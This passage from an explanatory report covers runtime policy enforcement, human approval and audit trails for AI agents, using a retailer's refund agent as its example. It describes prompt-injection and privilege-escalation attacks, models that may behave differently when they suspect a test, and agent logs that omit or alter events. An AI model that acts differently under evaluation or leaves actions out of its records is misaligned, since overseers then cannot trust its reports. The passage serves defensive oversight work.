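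A stored approval can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay of 42 cases in which 15 approvals later became invalid. A system that checked only once never revisited them, while one that tied each approval to the current state caught all 15. It held back 14 actions before they started. In the other case, the change came while the action was under way, so the effect had to be corrected afterwards.

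The same thing could happen with the $620 espresso machine. Suppose the supervisor approves the refund at 10:00, the customer's bank reverses the original payment at 10:05, and the agent tries to pay at 10:10. If the summary records only that the supervisor said yes, the customer could receive the money twice. The retailer should store the order, the amount and the payment status that the supervisor relied on, and cancel the approval if any of them changes.

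### When the history belongs to several agents

A bank has to separate advisers who know about a planned merger from its traders, who could profit from the knowledge. This separation is called an information barrier, and it is harder to enforce when agents pass work to one another.

Suppose a research agent reads the merger file and writes a summary. A planning agent requests the summary, then queries a trading agent about how a certain share price might move. The planning agent never opened the merger file, so its own path shows only requests to two other agents. The platform needs a record that the summary came from the advisory side of the barrier to block the second request.

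The shared state Σ holds that record. When the research agent opens the file, the platform adds a tag for the advisory side, and the tag passes to the planning agent with the summary. The barrier policy returns 1 if an agent with that tag proposes an action involving the trading side. Kaptein and colleagues argue that at least these tags and the highest sensitivity should come back with any delegated work. They leave open what else should come back and whether a violation by the second agent should count against the first.

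*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that traces information across agents in a similar way. Someone labels every agent, tool and database in advance, and the rules specify which routes between them are acceptable. None of the attacks in the paper's tests succeeded, including confused deputy attacks, and the protected agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as unprotected ones. The design assumes that the tools are trustworthy, and its decisions depend on accurate labels.

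Shared state would also catch the repeated $200 refunds that the refund agent's $500 rule allows. A running total in the task's summary would stop the third refund on an order, unless the customer opened a new ticket for each refund. Every ticket starts a new task with an empty summary, so the retailer should store the total with the order, where every copy of the agent uses the same figure.

Even a shared total can fail if two copies of the agent act at once. Suppose a customer has already received $200, and both copies propose another $200 at the same moment. Each check calculates a total of $400 and allows the payment, so the customer ends up with $600. Kaptein and colleagues' own company, Kyvvu, makes a policy engine with this kind of weakness. Its shared state takes a moment to update, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. For refunds, the retailer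 could lock an order's total while the engine decides, so the second request would wait until the first had finished.

### Useful work within a risk budget

A score doesn't settle how strict the company should be. Kaptein and colleagues express the choice as an optimization over all the company's agents:

maximize E[total u], subject to E[total v_T] ≤ B

Here E is the expected value, u is the usefulness of a task, and v_T is the score at the task's last step. In the simplest version, u is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. B is the risk budget. Setting B at 0.1 means the company accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks being completed at any moment.

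A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose the retailer tries four settings on 1,000 refund tickets and will accept at most three expected violations.

| Setting | Tickets completed | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 0 |
| Block scores above 0.3 | 900 | 2 |
| Block scores above 0.6 | 960 | 5 |
| Block nothing | 980 | 20 |

Blocking everything keeps violations within the limit but completes no tickets, so the objective has to include useful work. A security team judged only on violations has a reason to move towards blocking everything. The best choice here is to block scores above 0.3. The next setting would complete 60 more tickets, but it would also add three expected violations and take the retailer over its limit.

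The framework has no rule for which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. The retailer might finish refunds already in progress and hold new ones, or give priority to the customers who have waited longest. Either rule could be reasonable, but someone has to choose one before a busy day uses up the budget.

### How far to trust the score

Kaptein and colleagues present no experiment and describe their contribution as conceptual. The biggest gap they identify is calibration. If a policy assigns a violation probability of 0.7 to each of 100 actions, about 70 of them should turn out to be violations. Checking this requires many recorded paths with the real violations marked, and not enough of these records exist yet. Kyvvu's engine treats its scores as measures of severity instead of probabilities.

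The reporting agent's score of 0.68 can rank one action as riskier than another, but the retailer shouldn't add up such scores and report the total as expected violations, because they aren't probabilities. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 for names and addresses doesn't mean a 60% chance of a leak, and being on the third step of 15 doesn't give an agent a 20% chance of breaking a rule.

The formula also assumes that violations are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. With scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the true combined probability could be anywhere from 0.6, if the second violation happens only when the first does, to 0.8, if the two never happen together. The formula gives 0.68, so a retailer that blocked actions above 0.7 would allow this one, although the real risk might be 0.8.

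*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calls the independence assumption fundamentally unsafe for checking policies. In one example, an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. If the tool misses private data 10% of the time, independence implies that both runs will miss it only 1% of the time. But a tool that overlooks an unusual name once will probably overlook it again, so the real figure may still be 10%.

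Their alternative calculates the highest risk consistent with what the company knows. Suppose a file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and an agent redacts it with a tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with a second file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive. Under independence, the chance that the merged file is sensitive is 27.2%:

- The first file is still sensitive after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
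- At least one of the two is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

The worst case assumes that every redaction failure falls on a sensitive file, which raises 0.09 to 0.1, and that the two files are never sensitive together, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A rule that blocks sharing at 30% would stop the file under this calculation but release it under the first.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded agent actions from two benchmarks, using randomly generated error rates. The method that assumed independence blocked 70% of the actions whose worst-case risk was above the 0.5 threshold on one benchmark and 92% on the other. The new method blocked all of them and took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The tests measured how well each method estimated the worst case, not how often data leaked, and included only tasks small enough for an exact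 answer. On long paths that merge many files, the worst-case risk can reach 1 even when each file is low risk, so a company that used the new method on long tasks could block nearly everything.

Adding policies also raises the combined score. If 20 policies each return 0.05, which indicates little wrong, the combined score is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The paper is inconsistent about this, introducing the formula as one that doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies but later listing this growth as an open problem. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting each new policy in log-only mode.

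The budget has a separate flaw, because v_T counts only the last step. Suppose a supervisor approves the reporting agent's email without noticing the addresses, and the agent then marks the task as finished. That last step sends nothing outside the company, so the leak policy returns 0. The path by then has five steps, including the approval and the email, so the final score is 5/15, or about 0.33, all of it from the step count. The leaked email adds nothing to the total that the company checks against its budget. Conversely, if the platform stops a task at an action that scores 0.9, the formula still counts 0.9, although the action never ran. A better measure would use the highest score among the steps that the agent carried out.

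Most of these problems disappear when every policy returns only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, whether or not the rules are independent. There is also no probability to calibrate. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies in practice to work this way, such as "no payment without an order lookup first" or "no more than 15 steps". The retailer can use rules like these now and add probabilities when it has the data to test them.

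Graded scores are still useful for judgements that no exact rule can make. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of two messages that a classifier rates as 45% and 25% likely to mention a confidential client. If the company applies a 50% cut-off to each message, both pass. But the chance that at least one mentions the client is about 59% if the two are independent, and up to 70% if they aren't. A check on the combined risk would therefore stop the agent from sending the messages to an outside service.

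### What working systems have measured

Several research groups have built systems that enforce rules about an agent's history. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PCAS. It stores events as a graph instead of a list, with a link from each event to the earlier ones that influenced it. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the links backwards, through other agents if necessary, and applies the rules to everything it finds.

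One PCAS rule that would suit the retailer requires a refund to go to the payment method the customer originally used. PCAS takes that method from the result of an earlier order lookup, so the agent must look up the order before it can issue a refund. If the agent tries to send the money to a gift card instead, PCAS blocks the call and explains why.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler format. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the user must confirm the transfer. Other responses are to stop the task, take a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

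The two groups report these results, including some from a later version of the PCAS paper, which renames the system FORGE.

| Test | Violations or attacks | Tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAS, six customer service tasks | None in 90 runs | 48% → 93% | About 20% longer per task |
| FORGE, full airline benchmark | | 74.7% → 81.5% | |
| FORGE, full retail benchmark | | 86.3% → 87.4% | |
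| FORGE, AgentDojo | Successful attacks 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | |
| AgentSpec, coding agent | Over 90% of unsafe programs stopped | | About 3 milliseconds per check |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Hazardous tasks completed: up to 79% → none | Safe tasks 58.6% → 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |

A retailer should expect a smaller gain from PCAS than the first row shows. Palumbo and colleagues chose the six tasks because each tended to provoke a particular violation, such as adding baggage that a passenger had declined. On the full retail benchmark, the gain was only about one percentage point. That is still a good result, because the rules didn't reduce the amount of work done, but it suggests that on most retail tasks the agents were already following the policy or failing for other reasons.

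The drawback is clearer on AgentDojo, where FORGE stopped nearly all the attacks that had worked before, but the agent completed about a quarter less useful work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage an attack could do. A bank might accept this reduction for an agent that makes large payments, but the retailer might not for one that answers questions about delivery dates.

Nearly all the delay came from agents retrying after a refusal. The median check took less than a millisecond, so clear refusal messages can save more time than a faster policy engine. In the six-task test, a typical Claude run on the airline tasks lengthened from 44 to 64 seconds. The cost of running the models fell slightly because Palumbo and colleagues had moved about 2,000 words of policy out of the prompt and into the rules.

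PCAS can also miss an event that hasn't reached its graph yet. Some agent software starts several jobs at once, and the engine may evaluate an action before it receives the other jobs' messages. This is much the same timing problem as the two simultaneous refunds.

AgentSpec's results are encouraging about speed but provide less evidence about rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps. AgentSpec supports such rules, but many of the rules tested mainly checked the current action, such as whether a program contacts an unapproved website or a robot is about to pour water onto a laptop. In the coding tests, the rules also flagged 58 programs that a reviewer then judged harmless, so someone would have to spend time clearing false alarms.

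People wrote the rules behind these results. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules for the coding agent from a set of examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some failures came from copying the examples too closely. For instance, a rule about deleting critical files might protect only the files named in the examples. For the household robot, the model turned a vague instruction about spills into a ban on all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

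In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a larger role by having it write a new set of rules for each task before the agent starts. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the rules require the agent to list the recent transactions first. They then allow a payment only to a sender on that list, and only for an amount listed there. A fixed list of permitted tools couldn't set these limits, because nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the agent has read the transactions.

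The model that writes the rules reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an instruction planted in an email can't change them. Tiffany and colleagues tested the rules against the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. The rules made 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo impossible. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they made 62% to 85% impossible, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the rules as without them.

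Those figures show the best combination of security and useful work in this group, but the method relies on an honest user. At the retailer, the customer writes the request, so if the model wrote its rules from that message, a customer lying about the kettle could help to set the agent's limits. The retailer would do better to keep its own template for refund tickets.

Better evidence will require more detailed test data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether three collections of agent runs can be used to test rules that depend on an agent's past actions. The collections record enough to show whether an attack succeeded, but often omit the approvals, times and data sources these rules need. The researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. A retailer will have the same difficulty working out how many legitimate refunds a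 new rule would block, unless its records already include the missing details.

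## Deciding when a person must approve an action

When the gateway holds the $620 refund for the espresso machine, the customer waits until a supervisor decides. The retailer has to choose which actions are worth that wait. Each approval request takes a supervisor a few minutes, and a supervisor who gets too many may stop reading them properly.

### From approving everything to checking a sample

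At the strictest setting, a person approves every action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with this setting, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of an Anthropic study. The setting suits a new agent whose behavior is still unfamiliar. On a refund ticket, though, a supervisor who had to approve the order lookup, each message and the payment would save little time over handling the ticket alone.

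Having a person approve only the risky actions takes less staff time. The policy engine lets ordinary calls through and pauses the task when a call matches a rule, such as one for refunds of $500 or more, or when a policy score passes a threshold. This works only if somebody thought of the risk beforehand, because an action that no rule describes goes ahead without human review.

The retailer can also let the agent act at once and have a person check finished tickets later. Customers don't have to wait, but the reviewer can fix mistakes only after they happen. Checking a random sample shows how often the agent makes mistakes on ordinary work. Approvals can't show that because they cover only the unusual cases, so the retailer needs some sampling whatever else it does.

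Some coding tools use a second model as the reviewer instead of a person. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval for borderline actions. A model doesn't get tired, but a planted instruction that manipulates the first model may also work on the second. The retailer could reasonably use a model to pick out extra tickets for the supervisor to review, while still sending the supervisor every refund over the limit.

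### Sorting the refund agent's actions

Whether a person must approve an action depends on how much money is at stake, who loses if the action is wrong and whether the retailer can undo it.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Value at stake | Who loses from a mistake | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | None | The customer, after a leak | No approval |
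| Ask for a photograph | A second message can correct it | None | The customer, slightly | Sample afterwards |
| Refund $45 | Rarely worth the effort | Low | The retailer | Sample afterwards |
| Refund $620 | Only by asking for the money back | High | The retailer | Supervisor approves first |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if anyone notices | Up to the full price | The customer | Larger sample, plus every disputed refusal |
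| Answer a customer who reports an injury | No | Possibly very high | The customer and perhaps others | A person takes over the ticket |

Refusals are easy to overlook. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a cracked kettle doesn't qualify, no money moves, so the $500 rule doesn't apply. The customer bears the loss, and many customers won't complain. Since the retailer profits from such mistakes, its ordinary financial checks are unlikely to find them.

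The table would look very different for the retailer's recruitment agent. A rejected applicant may never learn that an agent made the mistake, and the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight may limit the company's choice.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Even a brief request can mislead the supervisor if the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent misread the photograph and reports a "confirmed pump failure". If the supervisor sees only those words, the approval adds almost nothing to the agent's judgement.

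The supervisor should therefore see the customer's actual message and photographs, and the price, date and earlier refunds from the retailer's records. The request should also show the exact payment that approval would release, the rule that stopped it and anything the agent couldn't establish, such as whether the machine had been descaled. The platform can put the agent's recommendation below the evidence so that the supervisor sees the evidence first.

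The supervisor also needs to be able to change the amount or ask the customer a question. A supervisor who can only approve or refuse will tend to choose whichever causes less trouble when the case is doubtful, and that is usually approval if an angry customer is waiting.

### The cost of reviewing

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tickets a week and refers 5% of them to a supervisor, who spends three minutes on each. These reviews take 10,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, a week.

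| Arrangement | Reviews a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every ticket | 10,000 | 500 |
| Refer 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Refer 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Refer 5% and sample 2% of the rest | 690 | 34.5 |
| Refer 1% | 100 | 5 |

Reviewing every ticket would take more than twelve full-time staff, which would defeat much of the purpose of the agent. Even 25 hours of review is hard to manage, because requests don't arrive evenly. If 150 of the 500 come in on the Monday after a sale, they take seven and a half hours to review, and some customers will wait until the evening. The retailer should also make sure that unanswered requests stay on hold or pass to another supervisor, for the same reason that payments should fail closed.

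A rough calculation can help set the limit. At $30 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1.50. Suppose that 1% of refunds are wrong and that the supervisor catches 70% of the wrong ones. Reviewing a refund of *x* dollars then saves 0.01 × 0.7 × *x* dollars on average, which exceeds $1.50 when *x* is above about 214. On these numbers, the $500 limit is too high. It would be about right if 0.4% of refunds were wrong.

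The retailer might still keep the limit at $500. The calculation leaves out the annoyance to honest customers, and it assumes the supervisor would catch 70% of mistakes even with a much longer queue.

### How carefully people review

That assumption is doubtful, and most of the available data comes from coding agents. Osmani writes that a programmer faced with a change that is hard to check may look it over, fall back on rules of thumb, ask a colleague, or let the agent be responsible.

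Anthropic's study covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through other companies' software. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Careful users would approve that many if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But they would then answer about 13 harmless prompts for every one worth refusing, and attention tends to drift during such work.

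Habits also change with experience. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the study, gives these figures:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could well be better oversight than clicking through prompts. Anthropic calls the change a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some of it may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start.

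The retailer should expect its supervisors to want fewer approvals as they get used to the agent, but it can't count on them to interrupt the agent more often. A programmer often sits in front of the agent and can restore the old version of a file. Nobody is watching the refund agent at three in the morning, and stopping it after the payment has gone out is too late.

These figures don't measure how many bad requests people let through. To find out, the retailer could plant ten false requests among each week's 500, such as a $620 claim with a photograph of a different machine, and block the system from paying them. Reading them would take half an hour a week. If supervisors caught seven of the first ten, their true catch rate could be between about 35% and 93%. Catching 70 of 100 over ten weeks would narrow the range to roughly 60% to 79%.

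### Singapore's guidance on accountability

IMDA's framework for agentic AI is official guidance on how far an agent should act alone and who answers for it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January announcement, emphasizes that humans are ultimately accountable. The current version dates from May 20. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the update added practices and company case studies on several subjects, including agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

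The framework has four parts. The first is for companies to assess and bound the risks before they deploy an agent, and the second is for them to make people meaningfully accountable for it. This order is sensible because the supervisor has a manageable number of decisions to answer for if the retailer first limits the agent to small refunds on recent orders.

Approval is hard to make meaningful when reviewers have little time. A supervisor who gets 500 requests a week and has five hours to read them can spend 36 seconds on each. The log will show a human approval for every large refund, but it would be unfair to hold the supervisor responsible for bad refunds that got through. The head of customer operations should be held responsible, because they set the workload.

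### Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can also loosen approval requirements in stages as evidence builds up. Utah has been trying this with medicines. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI draws up a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describes how the physicians' role changes.

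| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, Nolla has to get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. A company therefore can't loosen its own oversight just because it is pleased with the results. The retailer could copy this by requiring someone outside the returns team to approve each change in oversight.

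The agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) lasts 12 months and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It may offer only the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it.

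That last condition addresses a concern about an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she argued that once people have accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original got. The retailer's definition hash offers some protection against this. When the hash changes, the agent can go back to the stage in which a person approves every refund, at least for the kinds of ticket the change affects.

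The earlier pilot has drawn stronger criticism. Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending it in April, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs of this kind turn continuous human review into occasional review. They do so intentionally, and whether that is safe depends on how much the early stages can reveal.

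### Could 500 patients reveal a rare error?

The early stages are good at finding common mistakes. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100 by luck. The early stages are less reliable at finding rare mistakes. If an error occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming that the physician recognizes it.

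| True error rate | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not get through 500 patients without seriously harming any. After *n* cases without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Zero serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a rate as high as about 3%, and zero among 500 with about 0.6%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, physicians would need about 3,000 cases without a serious event.

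The monthly samples add evidence slowly. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. A physician reads 200 of them, so the sample has an 18% chance of including an error each month. Over nine months the chance rises to about 83%, but by then 18 patients would have received a wrong prescription. By reviewing every side effect, physicians should find some of these errors sooner, if patients report the side effects and somebody connects them with the treatment.

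Physicians can also miss an error because they see the same information as the AI. If a patient leaves an allergy off the questionnaire, two physicians may independently approve the prescription and both be wrong.

The Doctronic pilot shows that even "agreement" needs a definition. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI would miss a 95% target on the first measure and meet it on the second. The sample was small and the physicians reported the data themselves, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the gap, because it comes from doctors disagreeing with each other.

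How the reviewed cases are spread across treatments also matters. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for Doctronic's first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes approval of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A total of 250 renewals spread over 192 drugs would average 1.3 per drug, and physicians might never see the AI handle some of them.

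Nolla's numbers are easier to defend than they look because its task is narrow. The company chose acne as a well-understood, low-risk condition, and if the software enforces the drug list, the AI cannot prescribe a drug outside it, even by mistake. The list would then do more than the 500 reviews to prevent a disaster. The same number of reviews would be weak justification for letting an AI prescribe blood thinners.

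A record of 500 good refunds would justify checking the refund agent's $45 payments less. It would be a much weaker reason to remove the $500 limit, especially if only a few of those refunds were for expensive items.

### What Google DeepMind's 88% measures

Software development is further along. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

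The two facts are compatible because they measure different things. The Decoder's earlier report, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, described developers reviewing the code that AI generated. An engineer can have a model write every line of a change and still decide what the change should do, and reject or correct the model's attempts.

The 88% figure suggests that AI can do less work alone than its share of output implies. It is a poor measure of human effort, since a sentence of direction and a day of rewriting could both count as involvement. It also isn't a target for other kinds of work. If the refund agent needed help on 88% of its tickets, at three minutes each, the retailer would spend 440 hours a week on them. Refund tickets are more alike than code changes, so a good refund agent should need help far less often.

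### When a model suspects a test

The retailer would normally run the agent on test tickets before giving it more freedom. Good results there are useful evidence only if the agent behaves the same way on real tickets. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often consider that they may be in a test, so the agent might behave differently in real use.

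A model might take more care than usual when it recognizes signs of a test. The results would then be a poor guide to how it acts in everyday use, which is what the retailer needs to know. This can happen without any deception, since training may have taught the model to be cautious with text that looks like an exam.

If the agent handles 1,000 test tickets without a serious mistake and can't tell them from real ones, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 0.3%. But if it suspects that 900 of them are tests, only the other 100 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and that upper limit rises to 3%. The retailer may not know which 100 those are, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

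More realistic tests should help. Old tickets, with their spelling mistakes and blurred photographs, are harder to recognize as tests than invented ones about "Test Customer 7". Checking a random sample of live tickets is better still, since the retailer wants to know how the model behaves on those. The agent shouldn't be able to tell which tickets a person will read later.

The retailer can then raise its limits in small steps and check most closely the cases that have just stopped needing a person's approval. If it raised the limit from $500 to $600, and 80 refunds a week fell between those amounts, a supervisor could check each one the next day, spending four hours a week in total.

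## Keeping an audit trail that an outsider can check

When a customer complains about a refund the agent refused last spring, nobody at the retailer will remember the case, so the audit trail has to show what happened. It may also have to convince people who have no reason to trust the retailer. Tallam connects audit trails to another rule from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper: a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

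### What to record at each step

| Step | What the platform records |
|---|---|
| The task starts | The agent's identifier and definition hash, the running copy, the user and the ticket |
| The platform grants permissions | Each permission, its limits and its expiry time |
| The agent proposes an action | The tool and every argument |
| The policy engine decides | The version of the rules, the facts it used, their source and the decision |
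| A person approves or refuses | The person's name, the evidence on the screen, the exact action and the time |
| The tool replies | The result, with the payment system's own reference number |

Audit records can easily omit an action's arguments, which determine its effect. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points to a draft identity standard for agents whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments. A record that CS-014 requested a refund is of little use without the order and the amount.

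Every system involved should also store the same ticket number, so that an auditor can match records across systems. A draft on agent auditing at the IETF, the internet standards body, has a similar aim. The records it describes would link what the user wanted, who delegated the work, what the agent was authorized to do and what it did.

Suppose a customer asks for $180 back on a toaster oven, and the gateway refuses the call because the order is too old.

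| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:03:22 |
| Agent | CS-014, copy 17, definition 9f2c…e71b |
| User | The customer on order 51906; no employee involved |
| Task | Ticket 7730, refund request |
| Permissions | Read order 51906, refund it up to $180, message this customer |
| Proposed action | Refund tool: order 51906, $180 |
| Facts used | Order date July 15, 2026, from the retailer's database |
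| Rules | Refund rules, version 12 |
| Decision | Deny: the 90-day rule matched |
| Approval | None requested |
| Result | The gateway sent nothing to the payment system and returned an error to the agent |

An auditor can look up version 12 of the rules, add 90 days to July 15 and get October 13. The request came 30 days later, so the refusal was correct under the rules at the time, even if the retailer has since changed them. The definition hash matches the registry, so the agent was running its approved prompt. The permissions show that it couldn't have refunded a different order.

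The record doesn't show whether the oven was broken or what the agent then told the customer. The auditor would need the earlier tickets to see whether the customer first complained in September, when the order still qualified.

### Four properties of a trustworthy record

A log can be strong in one respect and useless in another.

| Property | Question for an auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the log include every refund? | A match with the payment company's list |
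| Attribution | Which agent, version and person were responsible? | Credentials and approvals, recorded by the systems that checked them |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the records since? | Hash chains, signatures and outside copies |
| Reproducibility | Do the same inputs give the same decision? | The saved facts and the version of the rules |

The policy engine follows exact rules, so its decisions can be reproduced. The model may produce a different step when run again on the same ticket, so the platform has to save the model's original output.

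Zhao mainly recommends deciding what would count as proof before anyone opens the logs. The claim "A supervisor approves every large refund" is too vague to check. A checkable claim names the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the retailer could claim that before CS-014 paid any refund of $500 or more in October, the approval system had recorded a supervisor's approval of that order and amount.

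A single $620 refund without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval system's log is complete. Supporting the claim takes much more work, because the auditor has to account for every large refund in October. If the retailer lost one afternoon of approval records, the auditor can't tell whether that afternoon's large refunds were approved, so it would be a mistake to call them violations.

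Zhao illustrates the method with an invented law-firm agent that emails documents. The firm says a person approves every external email, and its policy requires a permission issued by a separate server. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the server has no record of granting a permission, so the email contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor who read only the agent's log would have missed this.

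### Why the gateway's log is stronger evidence

The software that runs the model usually also writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software.

Such logs can mislead by leaving events out. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of the records, though each record still looked complete.

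Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked three models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records.

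A separate record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model, the programs the software ran and the files it changed, then compared this log with the agent's own. They fixed the comparison rules in advance and tested them on 84 runs with a model they hadn't used before. They found 64 of 66 alterations, and the test for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records.

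The gateway can play this role at the retailer because the agent cannot edit the gateway's log. Zhao gives a short proof that some outside record is necessary. Suppose the agent's own log lists two refunds, both with approvals. Those may be the only refunds it paid, or it may have paid another without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only that log can reliably tell which happened.

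The gateway's log also has gaps, because it covers only the calls that pass through it and the replies that tools send back. In another test by Dai and colleagues, software changed a failed result into a success before either the model or the log received it. The record of model traffic therefore contained the false result, and only the separate record of how each program ended exposed it. If the refund tool wrongly replies "paid", the gateway will likewise log a payment that never happened. The payment company's statement would reveal the error, and has the added advantage that the retailer doesn't write it.

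### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Many agents write a short explanation before they act. Suppose the refund agent declines to refund a kettle and writes that the crack looks like ordinary wear. A log can prove that the model wrote those words but, as Dai and colleagues point out about their own ledger, not that they are true.

The agent's explanation is more text from the same model, and it need not match what led the model to refuse. The customer's rude message may have mattered more than the crack. The retailer could test this by running the ticket 50 times with the rude message and 50 times with a polite one, keeping the photograph the same. If the agent refuses far more often after the rude message, its explanation left out the effect of the customer's tone.

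The toaster oven case is different because the policy engine made the decision. Its code returns a denial when the 90-day rule matches, so the recorded rule is the actual reason. An auditor should give that field much more weight than the agent's explanation. Model readers seem bad at telling the two apart. The three tested in *Hearsay* overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

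### A hash chain of three records

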